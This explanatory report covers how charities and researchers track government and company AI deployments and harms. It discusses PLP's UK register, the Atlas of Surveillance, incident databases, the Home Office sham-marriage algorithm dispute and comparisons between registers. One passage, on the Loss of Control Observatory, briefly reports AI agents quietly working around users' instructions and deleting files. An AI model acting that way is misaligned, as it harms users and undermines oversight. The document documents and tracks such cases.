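# Independent civil society tracking of AI deployments

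## What civil society trackers record and why they exist

Charities, campaign groups and research institutes in many countries keep public lists of the AI systems that governments and companies use, and of the harm that people attribute to those systems. On 9 February 2023, the Public Law Project (PLP), a British legal charity, launched a register of 41 automated tools that UK public bodies used to make or inform decisions about policing, benefits, immigration status and other matters. The government already had its own scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which consists of a template for describing algorithmic tools and a public hub for the finished records. ATRS records explained six tools in current use at that date, according to Public Law Project (2023).

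Both figures date from February 2023, and the official list has since become the longer one. PLP's register reached 55 tools that October and still had 55 in 2025, according to Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. The ATRS became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, and its hub held 59 records by May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). A 2026 corpus of the records, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, contains 136 from 73 public bodies, more than twice as many as PLP's register has tools. When the ATRS total had reached only seven, Public Law Project complained in *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent* that the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions had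 never submitted a record. PLP's own register had entries for both. The value of a list kept by a watchdog (a non-governmental body that monitors how others use AI) depends on which systems are missing from the official one, which can't be determined from the two totals.

### Uses and events

A deployment is the use of an AI system by an identifiable organisation for a real task. The existence of a model or a press release about it is not enough to count as a deployment. A deployment inventory lists AI systems in use, with one record per system or use. An incident database records specific events in which somebody alleges that an AI system contributed to harm or near harm, along with the sources that report each event.

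Inventories and incident databases record different things about a deployment, such as a Florida police force's use of face recognition software to look for suspects. In an inventory such as the Atlas of Surveillance, maintained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, that practice would be one datapoint linking a named agency to a type of technology. The datapoint would be the same whether the software had misidentified nobody or dozens of people. The AI Incident Database, which is worldwide, includes such a system only once something has gone wrong. Its Incident 1545 concerns Robert Dillon, whom Florida police reportedly arrested in error after an allegedly false match. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among 148 new records for May to July 2026, although the incident is dated August 2024. A second such arrest by the same force would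 add a record to the incident database without changing the inventory.

Inventories can record more than which tools are used and where, including what information is missing. PLP's researchers note how each tool works, which factors it relies on and what is known about its unequal effects. They also flag tools for which the public body has done no data protection or equality assessment, and grade how open the body has been. As of August 2024, PLP had rated 38 of the 55 tools as low transparency, 16 as medium and one as high, according to *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*, a post by Stuart on the welfare-rights forum rightsnet. About half had a public assessment of their impact on people with protected characteristics such as race or disability.

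Inventories can include systems that are not yet in use. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, runs a tracker of Indian face recognition called Project Panoptic, which listed 170 systems in June 2024. Only 20 were operational, according to Biometric Update's *India has 170 facial recognition systems, but only a handful are operational*. The rest were being tendered, procured or installed.

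*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes a dispute over whether official registers should list systems that are not yet in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute and others want systems listed before deployment so that citizens can have a say while a decision is still open. A 2025 proposal by Lorenz for a German national register would admit only systems that are or have been in use. Lorenz had found that only a quarter of the systems listed on an existing federal platform were operational. Both positions are reasonable, and they serve different readers. A campaigner who hopes to stop a purchase needs the early record, while a lawyer whose client has just lost a benefit needs to know which systems are running now. Including the status of each system would serve both readers, since a total count alone does not serve either of them well.

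### The main trackers

The builders of these lists give different reasons for making them. PLP's legal director, Ariane Adam, gave a legal one at the launch, arguing that nobody can challenge an unlawful process without knowing that the system behind it exists. Researchers at the Starling Centre in Canada adopted the name and the idea in April 2024. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) announced their register, which includes tools for predicting the outcome of tax cases and sorting visa applications. Joanna Redden of Western University compiled it from news reports, parliamentary papers and access-to-information requests, and 95 per cent of the entries were federal, according to CTV News's *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

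The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) created its *Atlas of Surveillance* to address a different problem. Much of what American police forces buy appears publicly in meeting agendas and company press releases, but nobody had collected it all in one place. The Atlas began in 2019 with 250 datapoints, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric surveillance database reaches 10,000 data points*. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that also published Lorenz's proposal, released its inventories of automated decision-making in Europe as editions of a report, *Automating Society*, in 2019 and 2020.

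The incident databases borrow their reasoning from aviation, where investigators record crashes and near misses so that others can learn from them. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, the November 2020 launch post of the AI Incident Database, states, "Avoiding repeated AI failures requires making past failures known." The database now belongs to a dedicated non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Charlie Pownall founded the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) in 2019, as beSpacific notes. It began instead as a private project on reputational risk, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*.

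The newest tracker, the Loss of Control Observatory, grew out of dissatisfaction with the older ones. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argued that databases built on news stories favour events that are novel, emotive or deadly, and so are likely to miss an AI agent that quietly works around its user's instructions and deletes some files. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and their Observatory looks for such cases in what users post on X. Of the trackers covered here, it deals most directly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute funds it, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Its latest dated total appears in a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

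Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) reports that Panoptic started in 2020. Panoptic's current total comes from Internet Freedom Foundation's *Facial Recognition Systems in India*.

| Tracker | Builder | Scope | Start | Latest dated size | Source for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Automated Government (TAG) register | Public Law Project | Automated tools in UK public bodies | 2023 | 55 tools (2025) | Public Law Project |
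| Canadian TAG register | Starling Centre researchers | Automated tools in Canadian government | 2024 | 303 tools (April 2024) | CTV News |
| Atlas of Surveillance | EFF and the University of Nevada, Reno | US police surveillance technology | 2019 | Over 15,000 datapoints (August 2026) | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Project Panoptic | Internet Freedom Foundation | Government face recognition in India | 2020 | 170 systems (June 2026) | Internet Freedom Foundation |
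| *Automating Society* | AlgorithmWatch | Automated decision-making in Europe | 2019 | 16 countries (2020) | AlgorithmWatch |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Harms and near harms worldwide | 2020 | Incident numbers up to 1,828 (November 2026) | AI Incident Database |
| AIAAIC Repository | Charlie Pownall and AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies worldwide | 2019 | Over 1,000 entries (undated) | beSpacific |
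| Loss of Control Observatory | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | AI systems acting against users' instructions | 2026 | 1,664 incidents (August 2026) | IT之家 |

The trackers count different things, so the size column can't be used to rank them. An Atlas datapoint can be a drone or a body-worn camera with no AI in it, while a single entry in PLP's register can be a tool that processes the data of millions of people.

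### Official registers and the OECD's monitor

An official register is a deployment inventory that a government publishes about its own systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 active repositories of public algorithms worldwide. Governments have easier access than outsiders to information about the systems they run, and they can compel agencies to report it. Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog with its own tracker of federal AI use, cites a Brookings review in which 41 US agencies documented more than 3,600 uses for 2025. A charity is unlikely to find that many by filing information requests. CDO Magazine's *Canada Launches First Public Registry Tracking Government AI Use* (2025) reported that Canada's new official register listed more than 400 projects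 and systems by mid-December 2025, compared with the 303 that Redden's team had found some twenty months earlier.

The weakness of official registers is that the organisation under scrutiny decides what to disclose. Peljto and colleagues collect the evidence on this. Cath and Jansen found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontentious municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems, but it puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section. Usually nobody independent checks the entries. The omissions are in areas where a wrong decision can deprive someone of their liberty or income, and PLP, EFF and the Internet Freedom Foundation have concentrated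 on the same areas.

In practice, the two kinds of list draw on each other, and directories sometimes mix them. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Registers Of Government Ai* lists 37 projects, including Rotterdam's municipal register and a French citizens' observatory of public algorithms. A watchdog can also use official disclosures as its source. Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, and a program at the Australian National University now checks every statement daily, saves a copy and records any change in wording. According to ANU School of Cybernetics' *About this tracker*, Ben Swift began archiving the statements while in the audience at a senator's launch of the public service's AI plan.

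Intergovernmental monitors work differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers news articles automatically and uses AI to write the summaries and explain the classifications. It held about 18,935 entries in the second week of November 2026 and about 19,533 at the start of December, according to the OECD site. That is more than ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. Much of the gap must come from method and scope, since the OECD's monitor also counts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. The November entries include Norway's curbs on new data centres and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese optical components, neither of which had hurt anyone. The OECD warns readers not to report the contents as its official view or that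 of its member countries, so an entry is not an official finding about the company or agency it names.

### Oversight without powers

None of the watchdogs in the table can inspect a system, switch it off, impose a fine or order an agency to hand over a contract. The closest they have to a power is the freedom of information request, a legal demand for documents held by a public body. Any citizen can make one, subject to exemptions. The watchdogs contribute to oversight by giving information to people who do have powers, namely judges, regulators, legislators and sometimes ministers. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) adopts a definition of transparency instruments that fits this work well, under which the instruments let people learn that a system is in use and then "demand answers and justifications".

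On 12 June 2023 a member of the House of Lords asked the Cabinet Office how many automated tools were in use at public authorities that had filed nothing under the ATRS, and what the government would do about compliance. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the question, which refers to the six published reports, the same number PLP had cited in February. The question does not mention PLP, so it is unclear whether PLP's register prompted it. But the government answered within two weeks, and a charity asking the same question in a press release could not have counted on an answer.

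A tracker is useful to such a person only if its staff find the system or event, verify it, keep the record up to date, and get someone to use it.

AI deployments are hard to find, even with many contributors. More than 2,000 students, journalists and volunteers have contributed to the Atlas of Surveillance, yet the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) still describes the result as the tip of the iceberg. EFF also tells readers not to treat the Atlas as an inventory of every technology in use, so a blank on the map doesn't show that a place has none.

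Verification matters more for a watchdog than for a ministry, because a watchdog's false entry accuses someone and a lawyer may rely on it. Titles in the AI Incident Database often include "reportedly" or "allegedly" for this reason, and because the records rest on other people's reports. Users can doctor screenshots of their conversations with AI systems, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard only the public links that some chatbots generate as impossible to fake.

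Small organisations visibly struggle to keep their trackers up to date. PLP's total did not change between October 2023 and 2025, and Panoptic's was the same in June 2026 as in June 2024. Perhaps additions and removals cancelled out, or perhaps nobody had time to check. Readers can't tell which from the total alone. Old records also become inaccurate, not just incomplete. EFF found face recognition especially hard to document because local governments kept abruptly freezing or abolishing it.

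The last requirement, a critical audience, is the least technical and probably the easiest to neglect. Kemper and Kolkman, whose work Peljto and colleagues discuss, argued that transparency leads to accountability only where such an audience can interpret what it reads and act on it. Evidence from the Netherlands supports this argument. Dutch oversight authorities and watchdogs, the readers best placed to act on an official register, told Nieuwenhuizen that the information in it was of limited use to them, and only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. PLP designed its own register for lawyers, researchers, journalists and people who want to contest a decision about them that they suspect involved software.

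## How watchdogs find out which AI systems governments use

Information about a government's AI systems goes missing at several points, and a watchdog needs a different method for each. In July 2026 mySociety, a British civic technology charity, discussed the problem with people from law, journalism, academia, technology and public policy. Some thought governments still publish too little. Others thought plenty is already public for anyone who knows where to look, and that the hard part is using it to influence a decision. mySociety's *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?* treats both views as partly right and distinguishes six failures that a general call for more data would lump together.

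mySociety did not match the failures to remedies, but the experience of the existing trackers suggests the pairing below.

| What goes wrong | Channels that can help | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|
| The public body never collected the information | Caseworkers, journalists, inspectors | They see effects, and often can't tell whether software caused them |
| The body collected it but did not publish it | Freedom of information requests, tribunal appeals, parliamentary questions | Legal exemptions and narrow readings of the question |
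| A supplier holds it | Procurement notices and contracts | They name the supplier but seldom explain the tool |
| It is public but scattered | Systematic searches by researchers and volunteers | Nobody can search for everything, and pages go out of date |
| It is public but lacks context | Impact assessments, court papers, specialist journalism | Officials write the assessments and redact them |
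| Nobody pools evidence of impact or has a way to use it | Networks of caseworkers, public registers, legal challenges | Each organisation sees only a few cases |

### Purchases, requests and official papers

Procurement notices usually appear first, and searching them takes minutes. A tender or contract award identifies the buyer, the supplier and often the price, sometimes months before the system goes into use. EFF gets many of its leads for the Atlas of Surveillance from GovSpend, a database of government purchasing records, according to EFF's *Methodology*. But a purchase doesn't mean the system is in use, as most of Project Panoptic's entries show, and EFF warns that an agency may abandon a technology without press coverage. Procurement records can also miss tools that a department's own analysts build, which may not need a tender.

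PLP depends heavily on freedom of information requests. In August 2024, according to figures that Stuart posted, it credited them with uncovering or improving understanding of 46 of the 55 tools on its register (83.6 per cent). A request can produce documents within three weeks, start a dispute that lasts three years, or fail outright. MuckRock's *Uncovering Algorithms* sorts its 53 American requests by outcome. Some agencies demanded payment, and others claimed that the documents were exempt or did not exist. Atlanta replied that the documents on its predictive policing software belonged to the vendor, PredPol. The right covers only information that a public body holds, so a request cannot obtain information that was never recorded.

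The impact assessment, in which officials describe what a tool does and whom it might disadvantage, is usually the document most worth requesting. Some officials are candid in these documents. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions has a medical matching tool for claims to employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, and that officials acknowledged in their own risk assessment that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestion. But the department that wants the tool also writes the assessment, and participants at the mySociety roundtable warned of "evaluation washing", where the language of evaluation makes a system look respectable without answering the questions that matter. They gave the example of a supplier's claim of 98 per cent accuracy, which means little unless the reader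 knows what the supplier tested, which mistakes make up the other 2 per cent and whom they harm.

Watchdogs can get more information through tribunals and courts. A public body that defends a refusal to disclose information has to give reasons, and the judgment puts those reasons on the public record. This is the slowest channel, and it works only for a system that somebody has already found. Judges can also read the disputed material in a closed session and decide to withhold it from the public.

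Parliamentary questions are much quicker. A member who asked the Home Office about sham marriages on 13 May 2026 had a reply by 22 May, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sham Marriage* (2026). But the member asked only what recent steps the department had taken, and an open question like that lets the minister choose the subject. The minister began by saying that the government takes such abuse extremely seriously. To learn about a particular piece of software, a member has to ask about it specifically, so someone must first have told them it exists.

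Inspectors and auditors can interview staff, watch them work and compare many agencies at once, without waiting for a document. When the Australian information regulator reviewed 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only 17 per cent disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. For 74 per cent, the regulator could not tell from public information whether they used the technology, and a volunteer searching online would have had the same problem. Some of those agencies may have nothing to disclose, since authority to automate isn't proof of use. The drawback for a watchdog is that inspectors choose their own subjects and report on what their remit covers, which may be efficiency and not fairness.

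### Odd decisions

The first sign of a system is often a strange pattern in its results. Public Law Project gives the example of benefit fraud investigations that disproportionately targeted disabled people. Caseworkers and lawyers with many clients are best placed to see such patterns. Nath Gbikpi, an immigration lawyer at Islington Law Centre in London, had clients with the same immigration status, but the Home Office investigated only some of them before their weddings. Gbikpi was not surprised to hear later that an algorithm was involved, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021).

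A caseworker can't identify a pattern from one odd case. mySociety's participants heard of 20 domestic violence charities that had each reported a single instance of a new trend. The problem and a possible solution became visible only when someone put the reports together. Casework is the only channel that can pick up harm a public body has never recorded, but reports arrive unpredictably and are poor evidence of causes. An unexplained refusal may come from software, a new policy or a tired official, and frontline organisations often don't know what to look for.

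Journalists can connect the two kinds of evidence by reading a leaked or released document and finding the people it concerns. They can publish within weeks, but they also make mistakes. EFF lists misinterpretations by journalists among the sources of error in its own data.

### One tool, from first trace to record

PLP's dispute with the Home Office over the department's tool for detecting sham marriages involved almost all of these channels. Under British immigration law, a marriage is a sham if the couple have no genuine relationship and at least one of them is marrying to get round immigration controls. Since March 2015, registrars have had to refer couples to the Home Office if one partner has limited or no immigration status. The Home Office can then extend the notice period from 28 days to 70 while it investigates.

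The earliest public description of the sorting process appears to be an inspection report by David Bolt, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration. *The implementation of the 2014 ‘hostile environment’ provisions for tackling sham marriage* (Bolt, 2016) was based on an inspection in August and September 2016 and reached Parliament that December. It describes a triage model, which staff called the "dial", that combined intelligence, risk profiles and registrars' suspicions to rate each couple red (liable to investigation) or green (free to marry after 28 days). The profiles left out nationality, which officials may use only with a minister's authority. Bolt, who was examining whether the scheme worked, recommended that the Home Office seek that authority.

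In April 2019 the Home Office introduced a version that used machine learning, trained on past marriage referrals. That same month the *Guardian* reported that officials had interrupted couples' wedding ceremonies to ask about their sex lives. Joe Tomlinson and Jack Maxwell recount in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Experimental automation in the UK immigration system* that software's role in choosing whom to investigate became public only later.

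PLP filed its request on 27 November 2020. It asked whether the Home Office's marriage unit "still" used a triage model, which suggests that the researcher knew of the earlier model. It also asked whether nationality was a factor and requested any impact assessments and internal guidance. On 17 December, the Home Office confirmed that the model existed and released two partly redacted documents, citing exemptions for crime prevention and personal data. One was a 15-page equality impact assessment. Officials wrote in it that the model used eight criteria, but the Home Office redacted the list. A graph showed that between 20 and 25 per cent of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed the triage, the highest rates of any nationality.

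This gave the Public Law Project (PLP) enough information to publish *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* on 3 February 2021. PLP described the tool and asked people who felt unfairly targeted to get in touch. In April, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published Gbikpi's account and a Home Office denial that the system was indirectly biased.

The rest took three more years and was mostly refusals. PLP had asked for an internal review on 14 January 2021, and after several reminders the Home Office upheld its decision on 22 June. On 22 September, PLP complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the freedom of information law. The Commissioner sided with the Home Office on 26 July 2022. PLP appealed, and while the appeal was pending the Home Office agreed to release two of the criteria, namely the couple's age difference and the number of trips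 they had taken together. A third, the registrar's observation of unusual behaviour, was already apparent from the rest of the assessment, and the other five stayed secret.

The tribunals had to decide whether publishing those five criteria would help people cheat. PLP wanted the criteria without their weights. It argued that people cannot change some facts about themselves, and that a would-be cheat who didn't know the weights could not tell whether changing any one answer would make a difference. The Home Office feared that criminal gangs would sell coaching. The First-tier Tribunal panel in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023) found it predictable that people would adapt their behaviour or answers, and dismissed the appeal on 1 February 2023. The Upper Tribunal judge in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) found no error of law in that decision and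 dismissed PLP's further appeal on 28 February 2024. He noted that PLP's two academic witnesses had given no opinion on the likely effect of releasing these particular criteria. This did not surprise him, partly because they did not know what the criteria were, whereas he had seen them in closed session. Any outsider who argues for disclosure in such a case has the same disadvantage, however expert they are.

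PLP lost a smaller point because of how it worded its request. It suspected that the nationality graph was based on a spreadsheet, and at the review stage it asked for the full analysis. The Home Office said it held nothing further. The Commissioner overlooked this part of the complaint and later apologised. The First-tier panel accepted that preparatory material might well exist, but ruled that PLP had originally asked only for assessments, not for the data behind them. The Upper Tribunal held that the panel could not have ruled on this point anyway, because the Commissioner had never decided it. A first request for "assessments and the data and analysis behind them" might have avoided the problem.

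Even so, the First-tier panel in the appeal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination". On 16 February 2023, PLP quoted the phrase in a formal letter to the Home Office threatening judicial review, according to Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. PLP had added the tool to its new register a week earlier.

Journalists later obtained figures on outcomes. Registrars referred 107,432 cases to the Home Office between 2016 and 2022, and it judged 1,319 to be shams, according to openDemocracy. The department extended the wait for about 15,000 couples, so it confirmed its suspicions in fewer than one in ten of those cases. The period begins before the 2019 model, so the figures don't measure that model's accuracy. The referral scheme still operates, and the Home Office has removed sensitive passages from the public version of its guidance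 for officers, *Marriage investigations* (2025).

### What goes into a record

The public papers on the marriage tool are enough to fill in the main fields of an entry in PLP's register, and they show much of what is missing.

| Field | What the papers establish | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and purpose | The Home Office sorts referred couples into those it will investigate and those it won't | Whether staff review every "fail" |
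| How the tool works | A machine learning model, in use since at least April 2019, combines eight criteria | The weight of each criterion |
| Factors | Age difference, shared travel, registrar's observations | Five other criteria |
| Unequal impact | Four nationalities fail at rates of 20 to 25 per cent | The figures behind the graph |
| Impact assessment | Officials completed an equality assessment | The redacted passages |

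PLP marks gaps with openness grades and with flags for discrimination risk and missing assessments. Of the seven Department for Work and Pensions tools on the register in August 2024, five had the lowest grade, among them pilots for detecting fraud and error in claims involving housing costs or self-employment. Lawyers can see from the grades where they will have to fight for documents. The flag for a missing assessment needs more careful reading, because an outsider can establish that no assessment is public but not whether officials ever carried one out. mySociety distinguishes between information that nobody collected and information that nobody published, and only the first would suggest that the department had neglected the assessment.

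A newer template, *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* by Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini, deals with this more explicitly. It contains 50 questions in 14 categories, which a network of civil society groups and academics developed with UNESCO's support between September 2025 and April 2026. Users should answer "Unclear" whenever the evidence is indirect or concerns a general policy rather than the system itself. They should also separate what an institution states about a system from what independent sources have observed, and list any information that remains unavailable in a final field.

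The marriage tool would be a hard case for those rules because official statements about its use of nationality seem to conflict. Officials wrote in the impact assessment that the triage process used nationality data but that nationality alone did not determine the result, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In September 2022 the Home Office told the Commissioner that age difference was the only criterion related to a protected characteristic, a legal category that includes nationality. Both statements could be true if officials used nationality only to check the results afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the five secret criteria, so an accurate record would include both statements and mark the answer as unclear.

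The template's weakness is the amount of information it requires. Its developers compared 27 existing registers and similar initiatives and found that most recorded the names of systems and the agencies using them. Details of suppliers and contracts were less complete, measures of impact and human oversight were rare, and data on bias against particular groups were largely absent. For this reason, the developers marked 32 of the 50 questions as core, but a small charity would still leave many of those blank.

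### Canada's register and the Atlas of Surveillance

The Canadian TAG register covers a wider range of systems than PLP's. Joanna Redden and four colleagues spent two years compiling it, according to The Peak's *The government has been using AI… a lot*. Some entries are as sensitive as anything on the British list, such as face recognition at the federal police and the border agency. Others affect no individual directly. The food inspection agency tracks invasive plants and insects with AI, and the tax agency has used software to gauge the tone of its internal audit reports, according to The Logic's *Canadian government used AI in over 300 initiatives*. This breadth helps explain why the Canadian list is so much longer than PLP's. Canada's official register is broader still, because the 42 institutions in it also reported some systems that officials are only exploring, according to the Government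 of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

EFF's researchers describe the Atlas as open-source intelligence, the systematic collection of publicly available material such as news stories, meeting minutes and press releases. This method mostly avoids disputes over secret documents, and it suits American police technology because so much of the information is public but scattered. A web tool called Report Back assigns each volunteer one place and one technology, such as body-worn cameras in Tulsa. The volunteer searches for 20 to 30 minutes and logs the findings.

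EFF staff and several interns at the University of Nevada, Reno, then double-check each line. They can catch a volunteer's misreading of a press release, but they may miss errors in the press release itself. EFF concedes that it cannot exhaustively fact-check thousands of entries and invites corrections by email.

By December 2021, volunteers had completed just over 2,000 research tasks for the Atlas, which held more than 8,100 datapoints, according to EFF. Each task covers one technology in one place, so most of the data probably came from elsewhere. EFF staff and students had been collecting existing datasets from governments, journalists, other non-profits and sometimes surveillance vendors, and converting them to the Atlas's format. This is the fastest way to build an inventory, but it also copies the sources' errors and definitions.

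The methods suit different questions. Twenty minutes of searching can be enough to find out that a police force has bought drones, but it would not have turned up the Home Office's impact assessment. PLP's approach produces far more detail about each tool, but it takes so long that the list stays short. In a new Californian project that combines the two, student journalists do their own reporting and also file public records requests, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The California AI Inventory Project* (2026).

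### Chatbots and definitions

Civil servants also use general-purpose chatbots on their own initiative to draft, research, transcribe or write code. mySociety's participants pointed out that a public body may not know the full extent of this use itself. None of the channels reliably reveals it. Free accounts don't require a tender, and staff don't write impact assessments for tools they use informally. Information officers can search only existing records, and ministers can't tell Parliament about use their departments don't know of. A claimant who receives an oddly worded letter has no way to show that a chatbot wrote it.

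Official registers don't fully capture staff use of chatbots either. The UK government says it requires Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) records for tools that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about people. An official who pastes a case file into a chatbot for a summary is unlikely to think the tool needs a record, even if the summary shapes the decision. An inspector might learn more by surveying staff anonymously, but the survey would only estimate how many people use chatbots and for what, which is hard to turn into inventory entries.

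Other systems are left out because of how officials define AI. mySociety's participants worried that arguing over the term gives public bodies a "get-out clause", letting them reply that a system is not really AI or that a human checks the output. The UK Government says it tried to prevent the first reply with a deliberately broad definition of an "algorithmic tool", which covers statistical modelling as well as AI. But the definition still refers to complex algorithms, so a department could decide that a simple scoring system doesn't qualify. The marriage "dial" of 2015 might have been such a case. Bolt did not describe any machine learning in it, yet it gave couples the same red and green ratings, with the same consequences, as the model that replaced it. A list restricted to machine learning would have missed the tool for its first four years.

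Pointing to a human check is the more effective way for governments to avoid scrutiny, because data protection rules on automated decisions do not apply where a person is meaningfully involved. A First-tier Tribunal decision shows how unclear this test can be. The panel agreed with PLP that the marriage model was "an autonomous computerised decision-making system", but a few paragraphs later it held that the process was not solely automated, because a registrar starts it and an investigation follows it. In the panel's view, this weakened the case for publishing the criteria.

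PLP's register covers tools that make or inform decisions, so the marriage model belongs on it whichever paragraph is right. Other tools are borderline. The roundtable discussed transcription software in social care, which informs a decision if a social worker relies on the transcript months later to decide what happens to a child. Officials who bought the software as a typing aid would have had no reason to assess that use.

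## How complete and accurate the inventories are

Nobody has a full list of the AI systems that any government uses, so nobody can calculate an inventory's coverage, which is the share of deployments within its scope that it contains. In an OECD survey cited in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only three reported having a repository to which agencies must contribute. Another ten had voluntary ones. Researchers therefore have to infer coverage from how far two lists of the same country's systems agree, or from audits by people who can see an agency's internal records.

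### Registers in 72 countries

Das and Guha searched for national AI registers between 26 June and 11 July 2026 and found 17. They dropped Australia's, which is open only to members, and China's and India's, which outsiders can search but not download. They combined the remaining 14 with international collections by Public Sector Tech Watch (PSTW), a European Commission observatory, and by the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development (PIL/USAID). This gave them 8,368 records from 72 countries. They report 17 sources, apparently counting PIL and USAID separately, but their comparisons combine the two and so cover 16.

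The American inventory supplies 43 per cent of the records and the Dutch register another 18 per cent. A record isn't always a distinct system, since the same system can appear in several sources, and some registers list projects or uses rather than systems.

Das and Guha compared the registers by reducing their columns to 23 common fields. Every register had fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible, and 14 had fields for a description and a stage of development. Fields that would help someone challenge a system were much rarer. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals. The Dutch and American templates covered risks, the French and Dutch covered the legal basis, and the French and American covered external evaluation.

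Information can be absent because the template has no field for it or because officials left the field blank. The US template is the broadest, with 21 of the 23 fields, but it has the lowest average completion, at 54.9 per cent. Argentina and Singapore both reach 100 per cent, but their templates have only five and eight fields. Of the 187 fields available across all the registers, officials completed 115 in every record and 24 in fewer than half of the records.

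Completion rates alone understate how much the US inventory reports. Agencies fill in 55 per cent of its 21 fields, which is 11 or 12 answers per record and more than the Argentine or Singaporean inventory would contain if every field were filled in. But US agencies often leave the appeals field blank, so the extra answers may not be the ones an affected person needs.

The records also include many systems that are not yet in use. Of the systems with a stated stage, 49.5 per cent were operational, 26.9 per cent were in development and 16.6 per cent were pilots. These proportions vary so much between countries that totals are hard to compare. In the Dutch register 91 per cent of systems were operational, whereas 65.5 per cent of Colombia's were in development. Of the American systems, 44.6 per cent were in development, so the often-quoted total of more than 3,600 federal uses includes roughly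 1,600 that had not yet been deployed.

### How far two lists of one country agree

For seven countries, Das and Guha could compare the national register with an international collection. They identified 490 possible matches by looking for similar titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, and checked each pair by hand. They accepted 81 pairs as the same system and rejected any that were ambiguous.

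Agreement between the lists was measured by Jaccard overlap, the number of shared records divided by the number of distinct records across both. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Norway's register has 179 records, PSTW has 65 for Norway, and 48 appear in both. Together they contain 179 + 65 − 48 = 196 distinct records, so the overlap is 48 / 196 = 0.245.

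| Country | Records in national register | International collection | Its records for that country | Shared | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | PSTW | 65 | 48 | 0.245 |
| France | 120 | PSTW | 80 | 17 | 0.093 |
| UK | 133 | PSTW | 135 | 6 | 0.023 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | PSTW | 168 | 9 | 0.005 |
| US | 3,611 | PIL/USAID | 10 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Mexico | 119 | PIL/USAID | 4 | 0 | 0 |
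| UK | 133 | PIL/USAID | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uruguay | 28 | PIL/USAID | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Norway accounts for more than half of the matches. Some countries have no matches, but this means little because the PIL/USAID collection has so few records for them. The two lists for Britain are almost the same length but share just six records, so comparing only their totals would overstate how much they agree.

Das and Guha argue that low overlap may reflect different definitions or institutional reach and need not mean that either list is wrong, and they advise against treating either as the truth. Their comparison of templates supports their argument. When the same Jaccard measure is used to compare which of 23 fields each register has, the average is only 0.53. Registers that governments adopted within two years of each other were barely more alike than the rest (0.540 against 0.504, a difference that could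 easily be chance), so there is little sign of an emerging common standard. But we would also expect low overlap if a great many systems were on neither list.

### Estimating the number of systems on neither list

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they haven't seen. For example, they mark and release a catch of fish, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

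The same reasoning works for lists. Suppose the first list has n1 systems, the second has n2, and m are on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all N systems, the share of it that also appears on the first list (m / n2) should roughly equal the first list's share of the total (n1 / N). Rearranging gives the capture-recapture estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m

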